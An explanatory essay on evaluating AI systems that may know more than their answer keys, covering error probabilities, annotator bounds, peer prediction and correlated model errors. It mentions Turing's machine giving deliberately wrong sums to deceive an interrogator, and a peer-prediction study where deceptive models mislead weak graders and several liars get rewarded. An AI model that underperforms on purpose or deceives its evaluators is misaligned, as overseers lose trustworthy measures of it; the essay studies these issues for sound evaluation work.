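# Judging an AI That Rejects an Accepted Theory: How to Evaluate Systems Smarter Than Their Testers

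## The dilemma, and how to reason about a disagreement with the answer key

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Each benchmark has an answer key, which lists the answers the test treats as correct and the worked solutions behind them. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each answer matches the key. This works well while the people who wrote the key know more than the system. When the system knows more than they do, some of its correct answers will be marked incorrect. Each of these is called a wrongful fail.

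Suppose testers ask a very capable system whether general relativity is correct, and it answers no. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. It is an accepted theory, meaning one that nearly all experts in its field treat as correct at a given time, so the answer key has "yes" and the grader marks the system wrong. The system may be less intelligent than the testers thought, or their question may be faulty. Most people and machines that reject a well-confirmed theory are mistaken, and testers who forget this will accept many wrong answers. But if they assume that every such rejection is a mistake, they will never recognise a system that has found something new. Testers can see only the answer key, not the ground truth, which is the answer that is in fact correct, whether or not anyone knows it.

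### What the "no" could mean

The most likely explanation is that the system is wrong. General relativity has passed many tests, and *Tests of general relativity in pseudo-Newtonian approach* (2026) describes the classic ones: the orbit of Mercury, the bending of starlight by the Sun (measured in 1919) and the reddening of light as it leaves a gravitational field. In *The Earth is dragging spacetime around its orbit, just as Einstein predicted*, Randolph (2026) reported the best measurement yet of frame-dragging, in which a heavy rotating body pulls spacetime around with it. Two months later, Dumé (2026) reported in *Einstein's equivalence principle put to two new tests* that the theory had held up again, in space and in the laboratory. The gravitational-wave papers that begin with *GWTC-4.0* (2026) report 19 distinct tests of the theory, using signals from colliding black holes and neutron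 stars.

The system might instead mean that the theory is incomplete, as many physicists think. No attempt to fit general relativity and quantum theory into one framework has succeeded so far, as Lea (2026) notes in *The rise of 'quantum gravity?'*. According to *Black hole ringdown tests of gravity* (2025), physicists can calculate quantum corrections to general relativity consistently below a certain cut-off energy, but the theory yields no consistent quantum version at arbitrarily high energies. If the system means this, it agrees with the experts about the physics, and the disagreement comes from a badly worded question.

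Or the system might hold a successor theory that keeps every tested prediction of general relativity but departs from it somewhere nobody has looked closely. *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), a proposal for the next 25 years of a NASA physics programme, lists several such places: near black-hole horizons; in the violent spacetime of a merger; at cosmological scales, where general relativity fits the data only if dark matter and dark energy are included; and at the Planck scale, which is so small that a quantum theory has to replace it.

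Asking for numbers helps a lot in telling these cases apart, which a one-word answer can't do. A system that is confused about gravity will probably get Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight wrong. A system that means that the theory is incomplete will give the standard figures for both and then point to the high energies where the calculations fail. A system with a successor theory will also give the standard figures, and should be able to name a measurement for which its own theory predicts a different figure.

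### Newton's answer key and Einstein's

The answer key for gravity has changed once already. In 1916, an examiner whose key came from Newton's theory would have marked Einstein wrong on a question about Mercury's orbit. The point of that orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. Newton's theory, with the pull of the other planets included, accounts for most of this motion but leaves about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century unexplained. Einstein had calculated this remainder from his own theory in November 1915, as *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) recounts, so he would have included it in his answer.

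Einstein would have done fine on nearly every other question. For the tides or the orbit of Jupiter, the two theories gave answers that no instrument of 1916 could tell apart. "Correct" is a poor word to put in a test question because it can mean either that a theory is exactly true everywhere or that it is accurate within the tested range, meaning its predictions match measurements wherever people have checked, to the precision of their instruments. Newton's theory turned out not to be exactly true, but it remains accurate across an enormous range. Many physicists expect something similar to happen to general relativity. If so, the claim that general relativity is exactly true doesn't belong in an answer key. The claim that it predicts Mercury's orbit to within measurement error is about as safe as any in physics.

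The key to the Newtonian exam would have been wrong only on the few questions where the better theory gave a different answer. On an exam of a thousand questions, Einstein might have lost a handful of marks, all for correct answers, and finished just below a competent Newtonian with full marks. The total score would have ranked the two in the wrong order, and graders could have learned why only by examining the individual disagreements.

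The new answer key, general relativity, also took time to become trustworthy. *Shadow in the Galactic Center* reports that one of the first books on the theory, published in 1942 by Einstein's assistant Peter Bergmann, could cite only three confirming experiments. Bergmann noted that in two of them the predicted effect barely exceeded the measurement error, which left the numerical agreement open to question. The astronomer Freundlich had measured the bending of starlight at about 2.2 arcseconds, while the theory predicts 1.75. A tester who marked a dissenter wrong based on general relativity in 1942 had far less evidence than a tester has today. How much a disagreement should count against a system therefore depends on how likely the key is to be wrong about that particular statement.

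### The chance that the key is at fault

For a true-or-false question, we can make this precise with elementary probability. Let e be the share of the key's answers that are wrong, and let a be the share of such questions that the system answers correctly, judged against ground truth. Assume for now that the key and the system make independent errors, so that knowing whether one is wrong on a question doesn't help predict whether the other is.

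Four things can happen. Key and system are both right with probability (1 − e)a, and they agree. Both are wrong with probability e(1 − a), and they agree again, because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. The key is right and the system wrong with probability (1 − e)(1 − a). The key is wrong and the system right with probability ea. Only the last two outcomes produce a disagreement, so the chance that the key is to blame for one is

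P(key wrong | disagreement) = ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that the key is at fault equal the odds that the key is wrong on a typical question, e/(1 − e), multiplied by the odds that the system is right on one, a/(1 − a). These odds are even exactly when the system is as accurate as the key (a = 1 − e).

Take a key with 5% of its answers wrong. The figure is only an illustration, although real physics exams do contain wrong answers.

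| System's true accuracy | Its score against the key | Chance the key is at fault when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 7% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

When a system is mediocre, testers can safely assume that it is wrong in almost every disagreement with the answer key. When a system is right 99% of the time, the same assumption is false in about five disagreements out of six, because the system makes far fewer mistakes while the key contains just as many.

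The middle column has a ceiling of 1 − e, here 95%, because even a perfect system loses a mark on every question where the key is wrong. Scores near the ceiling are also too close together to be a good guide to how often each system errs. The 99% system makes one mistake in a hundred and the perfect system makes none, but their scores differ by less than a point. A score well above the ceiling ought to worry the testers. If errors are independent, no system's expected score is above 1 − e, so one that scores 99% against this key is reproducing many of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it has seen the key or learned from the same faulty sources.

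A score below the ceiling still carries some information. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, separate a model's true accuracy from its agreement with imperfect human labels, which many benchmarks have treated as the same. They prove that agreement is a lower bound on true accuracy if, wherever the label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. For true-or-false questions with independent errors, this condition just means that the system is right more than half the time. The condition fails when the system has picked up the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels, and a high score may then overstate how much it knows.

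Doctors faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They judge a new diagnostic test against a reference test, the "gold standard", and if they assume the reference is perfect, they blame the new test for every disagreement, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) give a worked example in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*. Of 200 people, 100 have a disease. The reference test catches 80 of them and a new test catches 95, and neither raises any false alarms. The new test correctly flags 19 of the 20 patients the reference misses, but all 19 are counted as false alarms. Its measured specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is therefore 84% when the true figure is 100%. The two tests disagree on 23 patients, and the reference is wrong about 19 of them, or 83%. The formula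 gives 81%, slightly less, because both tests make mistakes only on sick patients and so their errors are not quite independent.

Something close to this happened with a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Researchers had discarded the test because its specificity was only 73% when they judged it against growing the bacteria in culture. Lim and colleagues reanalysed records of 320 patients from a hospital in north-east Thailand with a statistical model that allows for errors in every test and estimates the accuracy of each from the pattern of agreement among three of them. They estimated that culture caught only about 62% of cases and that the discarded test's specificity was about 95%. The method needs several tests that work in different ways, and the modeller has to allow for any tendency of two tests to fail on the same patients.

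Independence matters just as much for AI. Suppose a system answers 99% of questions correctly where the key is right, but only 10% where the key is wrong, because it has usually learned the same mistake. With e at 5%, the chance that the key is wrong when the two disagree drops from 84% to 34%. People and models can share errors for many reasons, so we can't assume the table's 84% applies to any real system.

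When a question has more than two possible answers, the key and the system can disagree and both be wrong, so proving the key wrong doesn't prove the system right.

An error rate of 5% might suit a hastily written exam, but it would be absurd for the statement that general relativity is accurate within the range of its tests. For a theory this well tested, I'll use one in a million as an illustration. If a system with 99% accuracy disagrees, the chance that the key is wrong is about one in ten thousand. At 99.99% accuracy, it is still only about 1%. To reach even odds, the system would have to be wrong no more than once in a million questions of this kind, and no tester could establish that from a benchmark of a few thousand. So if testers know only that the system disagrees with the key, they should mark it wrong, even if it is the most capable system anyone has built.

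Testers usually have more to go on than the disagreement itself, and further evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose the 99% system, with odds of about one to ten thousand of being right, correctly predicts an experimental result that would be a hundred times more probable under its own theory than under general relativity. The odds rise to about one to a hundred, and a second, independent success of the same kind would make them roughly even. The most important number here is e, the probability that the key's statement is wrong, and it depends on what exactly the key states. For "general relativity is exactly true at all scales", e is far higher than one in a million, so answering "no" should hardly count against a system.

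### From one wrong theory to low intelligence

Suppose the testers settle the matter and the system was wrong. How much does that say about its intelligence in general?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, took a hard line on the human version of this question. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a lunch at an early conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. One guest, who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation and had better credentials than Yudkowsky, was a creationist who rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can be expert enough about thinking to build such a machine, or good enough at thinking to find the truth in a confused field, and still be a creationist today. He answers the objection that Newton was a Christian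 by arguing that Newton had an easier job, since he only had to invent what undergraduates now learn in their first year.

Readers objected in the comments. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an atheist, saw no reason why a creationist couldn't solve the scientific and engineering problems of AGI. He allowed that creationists might have lower IQs on average, but thought the correlation too weak to decide an individual case when more specific information is available. Another commenter listed people who had made major contributions to the theory of rationality despite apparently irrational religious views, including Thomas Bayes, Robert Aumann and Saul Kripke. The commenter also mentioned Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel prize for a method of copying DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS.

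The counterexamples defeat any strict rule, but they do less to weaken two narrower points in Yudkowsky's argument. The first is that an error about evolution is relevant to work on general intelligence, because evolution produced the only general intelligence anyone has studied. The second is that the guest had set aside a large body of evidence on the authority of a text, and a person who does that once may do it again. Both points also apply to an AI. If a system rejects general relativity because it has misread what the theory predicts, testers have reason to doubt its other physics. They have much less reason if it can reproduce every standard prediction and gives a calculation to support its dissent.

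When we infer a person's general ability from one error, we rely on experience of how abilities and beliefs go together in humans. That inference carries over badly to AI. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) makes a similar point about intelligence tests. People who can solve a certain kind of visual puzzle also tend to reason flexibly, but it is easy to imagine a machine that solves the puzzles perfectly and can do nothing else.

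Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop a similar argument more fully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals across many environments. Because there are many kinds of goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, they argue that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. They therefore expect a machine that works very differently from a brain to combine superhuman insight with mistakes few humans would make, sometimes within one subject. Their main example is image recognition, where a change too small for the human eye to detect can make a program mistake one object for another. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as evidence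 that humans lack general intelligence. They also say that excellent results on one kind of task don't establish broad ability.

Their conclusion covers only errors "on their own". Many errors across many subjects would still count against a system, and so would one error that exposes a bad method. But if they are right that a blunder about gravity is weak evidence about a system's programming, then an excellent record in programming is also weak evidence about its answers on gravity. The accuracy a in the formula therefore has to be the system's accuracy on questions like the disputed one, and testers may have less evidence for estimating that than they might hope.

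### Choosing between experts without being one

A tester whose system's physics may be more advanced than the textbook's faces what the philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/expert problem. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice who can't rely on any opinions of their own about the subject has to decide whom to believe. Here the two experts are the system and the scientific community behind the answer key. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

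Arguments are hard for a novice to use directly, because a novice can't check most of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the dispute goes. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is a weak sign that the first side has more expertise. The sign is weak because a skilled debater can look well informed through polish alone.

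The agreement of other experts is probably the strongest evidence against a system that rejects general relativity, but its strength comes from the experts' independence rather than their number. Goldman uses probability to show that a second believer adds nothing if that person would be just as likely to follow the first believer into error as into truth. A guru with a thousand devoted followers therefore counts as one opinion. For the same reason, Goldman says, creationists would not deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists even if there were more of them. The support for general relativity is strong by this standard because it comes from separate groups with separate instruments, any of which could have found a discrepancy. If a thousand copies of one AI model all rejected the theory, their agreement would add very little to the opinion of a single copy.

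Credentials also measure agreement, since the people who award a degree check that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. An AI system's nearest equivalent is its benchmark scores, and those come from answer keys too. Using them to decide whether a key is wrong is a little circular, although scores in areas where the key is reliable still help.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company has an obvious interest in claiming that its own model has overturned a theory. A whole discipline can also be biased, which is harder for an outsider to spot.

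Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Checking an expert's past answers doesn't always require expertise, because a statement that is beyond a novice at one time can be obvious at another. Almost nobody in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see the answer. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. The evidence is stronger when each question has a huge number of possible answers, because a run of correct answers is then very unlikely to be luck. But track records are often unavailable when a decision is due. Goldman's example is a juror, who can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

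All five kinds of evidence are mainly ways of judging the speaker. The alternative is to judge the issue itself, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, notes that his successors share his view that this is much less promising. For some questions, though, an AI system can make the issue easy to judge. Suppose an answer key lists 8,051 as a prime number and a system objects that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the key is wrong, however poor the system's record is. A short piece of evidence like this, which proves a specific error and can be checked on its own, is called a witness. When a mathematical argument is too long to check this way, the system can write it in a formal language and submit it to a proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies every step.

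There is no such shortcut for a physical theory. A system that rejects general relativity can point out a checkable error in someone's derivation, but only an observation can show that the theory itself fails, and that observation may take years. There is also no general method yet for evaluating answers that no human can check. Burden judged in 2024 that no approach was entirely satisfactory once a system outperforms the combined efforts of humanity on a task. For example, testing a system's answers for logical consistency will miss a false belief that the system holds consistently.

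## Tests that use human agreement as the answer key

Some tests of machine intelligence use what people would say as the answer key. Alan Turing proposed the best-known one, the imitation game, in 1950. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often guess wrong, so a good answer is one that a person might have given, whether or not it is true.

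Turing saw that a machine could fail his test by being too good at arithmetic, because an instant, correct answer to a hard sum would give it away. He replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105,621, which is 100 too low.

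This helps the machine pass but makes the test less useful for measuring ability, because the transcript can't show anything above the human level. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He said this objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. Passing is therefore evidence of intelligence, but a machine may fail only because it is unlike a person. For example, a system would lose if it corrected the interrogator's physics with a calculation no human could do.

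### McKinstry's yes-or-no questions

Chris McKinstry designed the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test to give a program a numerical score instead of relying on an interrogator's impression. He gathered about 80,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Earth a planet?", "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" and "Do people sometimes lie?" A program answers a selection of them and earns a point each time it matches the human consensus. On 20 questions, a program that guesses will get 10 on average, and its chance of getting all 20 is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The test was meant to detect whether a program has any intelligence, not to measure how much. McKinstry proposed that a program has some if it keeps scoring far above chance on questions it hasn't seen before.

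A few mistakes in the consensus do little harm to that aim. If the consensus is wrong on one question in a 20-question test, a system that knows every true answer scores 19, and a guesser would do that well only about once in 50,000 attempts. The mistakes become a problem when testers use the same score to rank capable systems. Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Question | People who say yes | Answer key | True answer |
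|---|---|---|---|
| Is Earth a planet? | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Sun bigger than a foot? | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Do people sometimes lie? | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| Do seasons happen because Earth's distance from the Sun changes? | 60% | Yes | No |
| Is there gravity at the height where the space station orbits? | 35% | No | Yes |

A system that knows all the true answers scores three out of five, while one that copies majority opinion scores five, as does a person who holds both misconceptions. A more lenient rule could give each answer a fraction of a point equal to the share of people who chose it. The copier would still win, but by a smaller margin, with 4.21 points to the knowledgeable system's 3.71. Most of McKinstry's questions were too easy for the public to get wrong, but if the consensus were wrong on just 1% of 80,000 questions, a system that knew every true answer would score 800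 points less than one that always matched the consensus.

McKinstry later ran a project called Mindpixel, which collected such propositions from volunteers online. It downgraded and eventually excluded volunteers whose answers consistently differed from the majority's. This is a sensible way to remove vandals, but it would also exclude someone who knew better than the majority.

Specialists write the answer key to an ordinary exam, but human behaviour still affects which questions the exam contains. Exam makers try out questions on a sample of people and keep the ones that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, using a set of statistical methods called item response theory. In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Roschelle points out that a question that separates good students from poor ones may not separate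 good models from poor ones. A high mark in a law exam is evidence of a person's wider legal ability only because researchers have compared people's marks with their other work.

Roschelle compares ChatGPT to a housepainter who had learned a little about many areas of physics from encyclopedias. The comparison no longer fits the best models, but the statistical argument still holds, and it applies to low marks as well as high ones. The same statistics can sometimes reveal that the key has the wrong answer to a question, because the strongest candidates will tend to be marked wrong on it. This doesn't work if the strongest candidates share everyone else's mistaken belief.

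### Working out accuracy from agreement

If people's answers are unreliable, it might seem that testers can learn nothing from them about a system that knows more. In fact they can learn quite a lot, provided that the errors are independent. Take two judges who answer the same true-or-false questions with accuracies p and q. Like the key and the system earlier, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

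g = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the same expression when they work out how often two unrelated language models should agree. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a neater form:

2g − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If a judge is right with probability p, then 2p − 1 is the judge's edge over guessing. It is 0 for a judge who flips a coin and 1 for a judge who is never wrong.

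Suppose two equally accurate people agree on 68% of questions. Then 2g − 1 is 0.36, which is the square of their edge, so each has an edge of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%. Now suppose a system answers the same questions and agrees with each person 77% of the time. Then 2g − 1 is 0.54, which is 0.6 times the system's edge, so the system has an edge of 0.9 and an accuracy of 95%. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. Scored against either person's answers, the system would get only 77%, just below the ceiling of 80%.

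With three judges, we don't have to assume that the two people are equally good. We compute 2g − 1 for each of the three pairs, multiply the two values that involve the system, and divide by the third. Here that gives 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81, the square of the system's edge.

But agreement can't show which side is right. Two people who were each right only 20% of the time and a system that was right 5% of the time would produce the same figures, 68% and 77%. Testers have to assume that their judges do better than guessing. That assumption is safe for questions about feet and planets, but less safe for questions known for fooling people.

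A different assumption about the errors can also make the correction lower a score instead of raising it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates a system's accuracy against human labels from its accuracy against labels that a language model wrote. The method assumes that the system matches the model's label equally often whether that label is right or wrong. For a system that matches 77% of the labels on a true-or-false test, where the labels are 80% accurate, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23, or 66%. With independent errors, the same two numbers gave 95%.

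### Certifying a model as better than its annotators

In 2021, Xu and colleagues assumed less than full independence and derived bounds instead of exact figures. Besides the lower bound described earlier (a model's agreement with the human labels), they prove that the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators. The proof uses the fact that two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. For two people who agree 68% of the time, the upper bound is √0.68, or about 82.5%, a little above their true accuracy of 80%.

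If the model's lower bound is above the people's upper bound, the model is better than the average annotator. The bounds are cautious enough that the 95% system in the example wouldn't qualify on its agreement with one person, since 77% is below 82.5%. It would qualify if compared with the majority vote of three such people, which is right 89.6% of the time, because it would agree with that vote 85.6% of the time.

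Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on questions with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 pictures and named the most common colour, and the test was repeated for shapes. Both assumptions held. They then turned to language tasks, where the true answers are unknown. For judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, they estimated an upper bound of 93.9% for people, and a model called StructBERT agreed with the human labels 97.1% of the time. With so few reviews, they were only 62% confident that the model was really better. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a model called SemBERT scored 91.9% against a bound of 87.9%, with confidence above 99.9%. On a finer five-way rating of the same kind of review, no model came close to the bound.

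These results are now of historical interest, and the models beat a modest standard, since the average annotator is not an expert. The models had also learned from labels that similar annotators wrote, so they may share the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct answers to check the assumptions on each new task.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such comparisons. Selecting the items that a group of raters disagree on makes any rater outside the group look good. The paper examines language models that rate summaries of computer code. On the summaries that human raters disagreed about, GPT-4 Turbo matched the pooled human verdict much better than the raters matched one another, which looked like superhuman judgement. But when the researchers took one human out of the group and put that person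 in the model's place, the human had a lead of similar size.

### Ranking models without an answer key

Testers who only want to know which of several models is best need less information. In the formula, if one judge's accuracy q is fixed above 50%, agreement with that judge rises whenever p does, so ranking the models by agreement gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, prove a general version for any reference model that does better than guessing and whose answers are independent of the tested models' answers. Strictly, the result also requires infinitely many questions.

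Real models don't make independent errors, so Yuan and colleagues designed a procedure called PEEM to reduce the problems this causes. It uses every model as a reference for the others. Each model's score is its average agreement with the rest, which all count equally at first. PEEM then gives more weight to the models with higher scores and recomputes the scores until they stabilize. Next it drops the lowest-weighted model from the set of references and repeats the process until the average score stops rising.

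On seven branches of a mathematics benchmark, PEEM ranked 16 language models in almost the same order as the true answers did, with an average rank correlation of 0.989 (1 would mean an identical order). Simple averaging reached 0.938. But the models differed widely in accuracy. In precalculus, the best answered 40% of the problems correctly and the worst about 1%. It is much easier to rank such a group than to separate several systems near the top.

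The same experiment suggests that weak references can mislead. Agreement with the strongest model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. For the weakest model the correlation was −0.39, so using it as the only judge would have tended to favour the worse models. A system far ahead of all others would have only weak references, but Yuan and colleagues couldn't test that case because they needed questions whose answers people already knew.

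### Predicting what the other expert will answer

All these methods give a system credit for agreeing. A method called peer prediction can give credit for disagreeing in the right way, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models. Their slides, headed "Evaluating Expertise as a Layperson", introduce the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, because that is the ratio of the radii. The correct answer is four, because rolling the same distance along a straight line takes three turns and going around the circle adds one more. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college admission test, and the person who set it got it wrong.

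A tester can also ask everyone to predict what the others will say. Someone who knows that the answer is four can often guess that most people will say three, while someone who says three will probably expect everybody to say the same. The rule in the slides is that Alice is the better expert if she predicts Bob's answer correctly and he fails to predict hers, which a tester can check without knowing any geometry.

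The rule would have worked well for Einstein in 1916. He could have told an examiner what a Newtonian would calculate for Mercury's orbit, but a Newtonian who hadn't read his papers couldn't have predicted his answer. The rule would work just as well for a crank who rejects general relativity. The crank knows that physicists accept the theory, while a physicist who knows nothing about the crank will wrongly expect him to accept it too. The slides rule this case out by assuming that both people are honest, start from the same beliefs about what is likely, and draw perfect conclusions from what they learn. A crank doesn't meet the last two assumptions, and an AI system may not either.

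In the full method, participants no longer make the predictions themselves. A third model, which can be small and weak, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer in front of it. The participant whose answer it saw earns the difference:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Here the source is the participant who gets the score, and the target is the one whose answer the third model tries to predict. An informative answer makes the target's answer less surprising to the third model and earns the source a positive score. Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share the same starting beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by lying if the rest are honest, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score.

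The tests covered about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. A small model asked to grade answers directly did worse than guessing when the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones when the model giving the answers was over 100 times larger than the model making the predictions. The proposed explanation is that a weak predictor can't solve the question itself and has to rely on the answers it sees, so misleading answers noticeably worsen its predictions.

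The results varied a lot by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its true accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, which is close to what McKinstry's questions covered, it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. The method can also fail when too many participants deceive. With four participants and a mid-sized predictor, it punished a single liar but rewarded the liars when there were two or three, although a much smaller predictor did better.

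The slides briefly mention a more serious problem for a system that has found something new. If Alice knows something that nobody else knows, telling the truth about it doesn't help anyone predict the others' answers, so she has no incentive to report it. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that she can't be sure she is the only one who knows it, but the slides describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

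### When the judges have learned the same mistake

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. Suppose that in the earlier example, both people have learned the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions. Their errors on the rest are independent, and each person is still 80% accurate overall. They now agree 82.2% of the time instead of 68%, so the formula overestimates their accuracy.

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with each person | Accuracy according to the formula |
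|---|---|---|---|
| Either person | 80% | 82.2% | 90.1% |
| System that shares the 10% of mistakes and makes no others | 90% | 90% | 99.8% |
| System that makes no mistakes | 100% | 80% | 87.4% |

The perfect system scores lowest, below the people it surpasses, while the system that repeats their misconceptions gets a nearly perfect score. The problem can't be detected from the agreement figures. A question about general relativity could easily be in that 10%, because nearly everyone who answers it, human or machine, learned the answer from the same books.

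Language models share mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The overlap grew with capability, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 349 models in its largest dataset, likewise finds that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. Models also resemble each other in what they select from a text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had models and people pick out sentences from documents. Two models from 2026 agreed about three times as strongly as two from 2024, after correcting for chance, and more than four times as strongly as two human readers.

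This affects the marks models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, and each tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled its own. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

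Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli converted the average correlation φ between their errors into an equivalent number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The difficulty of the questions, as measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. Kohli also tried a standard statistical method much like the one Lim and colleagues used on the melioidosis records, but it did slightly worse than counting votes.

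Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were marked wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but they may have been right on some of those. The main finding doesn't depend on this answer key, since a second task with fixed correct answers gave almost the same result, 2.0 independent votes. Human panels did better; Kohli estimated that ten annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

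*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about 14% of the questions, the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

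Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers at a time from models on graduate-level science questions and mathematics problems. On the science questions, the models' answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Some shared errors come from how testers pose the question. In *NepPlural* (2026), models sorted Nepali comments about migration by the attitude they expressed. Three leading models agreed with one another but scored only 0.32 to 0.39 against careful human labels, while a native speaker scored 0.80. The models were assigning attitudes to comments that expressed none. When they could answer "none", they matched or beat a native speaker on a closely related measure. This kind of error is fairly easy to fix, but the testers found it only because they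 had human labels for comparison.

Choosing judges from different companies is the usual remedy, and it turns out to be a weak one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are r and s, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that happens with probability

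rs + ρ√(r(1 − r)s(1 − s)).

When one model misjudges 10% of false claims and another misjudges 5%, both will be wrong on 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the first model shares all of the second's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. The individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate judge may be a better choice than a less similar one.

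Comparing models two at a time can also miss mistakes that all of them make. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were marked wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. Chen attributes the excess to a cause common to all the models, which pairwise figures cannot capture. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because every model that solved those problems correctly would be marked wrong.

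## Physics exams on which models were marked wrong for right answers

Someone has to work through a failed question to find out whether the models or the answer key got it wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a team led by Yale University (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to review questions from their own subfields on six widely used physics benchmarks. The team had reason to suspect the answer keys, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32% on one of these benchmarks and 47% on another, while physicists who used such models in their research found them very capable.

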